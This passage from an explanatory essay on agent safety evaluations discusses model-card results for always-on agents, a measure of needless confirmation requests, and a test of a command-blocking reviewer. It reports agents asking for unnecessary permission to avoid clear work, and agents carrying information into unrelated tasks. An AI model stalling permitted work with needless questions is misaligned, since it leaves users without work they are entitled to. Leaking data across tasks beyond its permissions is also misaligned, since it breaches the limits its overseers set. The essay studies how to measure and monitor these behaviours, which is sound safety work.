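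The Astra card also covers "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model and handle one task after another. In one test, each episode had a first task, five or ten related intermediate tasks, and a final task. The agent's permissions often changed without anyone telling it. OpenAI observed no severe breaches. Moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of episodes with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of those with ten. If every task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would raise the rate only to about 14%. The risk per task may therefore grow as the work continues. A reward based on short rollouts would not teach an agent to handle that growth.

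### Measures of needless questions

An agent can cause less harm because its judgement has improved or simply because it asks more questions. The published results of the workplace test include the number of harmful outcomes, but not the number of questions asked or tasks finished, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The GPT-5.4 card lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours OpenAI tracks in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and charts how common each one is. The GPT-5.6 card defines the agent version as asking for permission as a way to avoid work, when the task is clear and no policy requires a question. OpenAI uses this definition to test whether a monitor can detect the behaviour from the model's reasoning, but doesn't report how often it occurs. Cursor's Composer learned a similar behaviour.

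OpenAI's test of Auto-review is a better model for such a measure. Auto-review is a separate program that blocks dangerous commands before the agent can run them. For dots, OpenAI gave the reviewer 30 forbidden actions in each of six categories, along with 5,000 unedited requests from employees' normal use, and measured how many of each it blocked. Measuring both shows when a reviewer does well on the forbidden actions only because it blocks everything. Developers could likewise report the share of dangerous actions an agent asks about next to the share of routine ones.

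Approval rates from real use, such as Anthropic's for Claude Code, can't fill the gap, because they don't show which prompts were needless. Comparing companies is even harder. thezvi notes in *GPT-5.6* that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their detailed tests only on their own models, and that changes in method make many of OpenAI's results incompatible with its older cards. For example, OpenAI reported a rate of level-3 conduct of 0.01% for GPT-5.5, and the Astra card reports 0.135% for Sol. The tasks and the monitor had changed, so the difference doesn't mean that Sol was 13 times as reckless.

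Outside researchers could avoid these problems by running the same matched pairs on every company's agents and counting how often each agent asks and how often it finishes the task. This would show whether an agent's caution grows with the stakes, even if its developer never publishes the reward.
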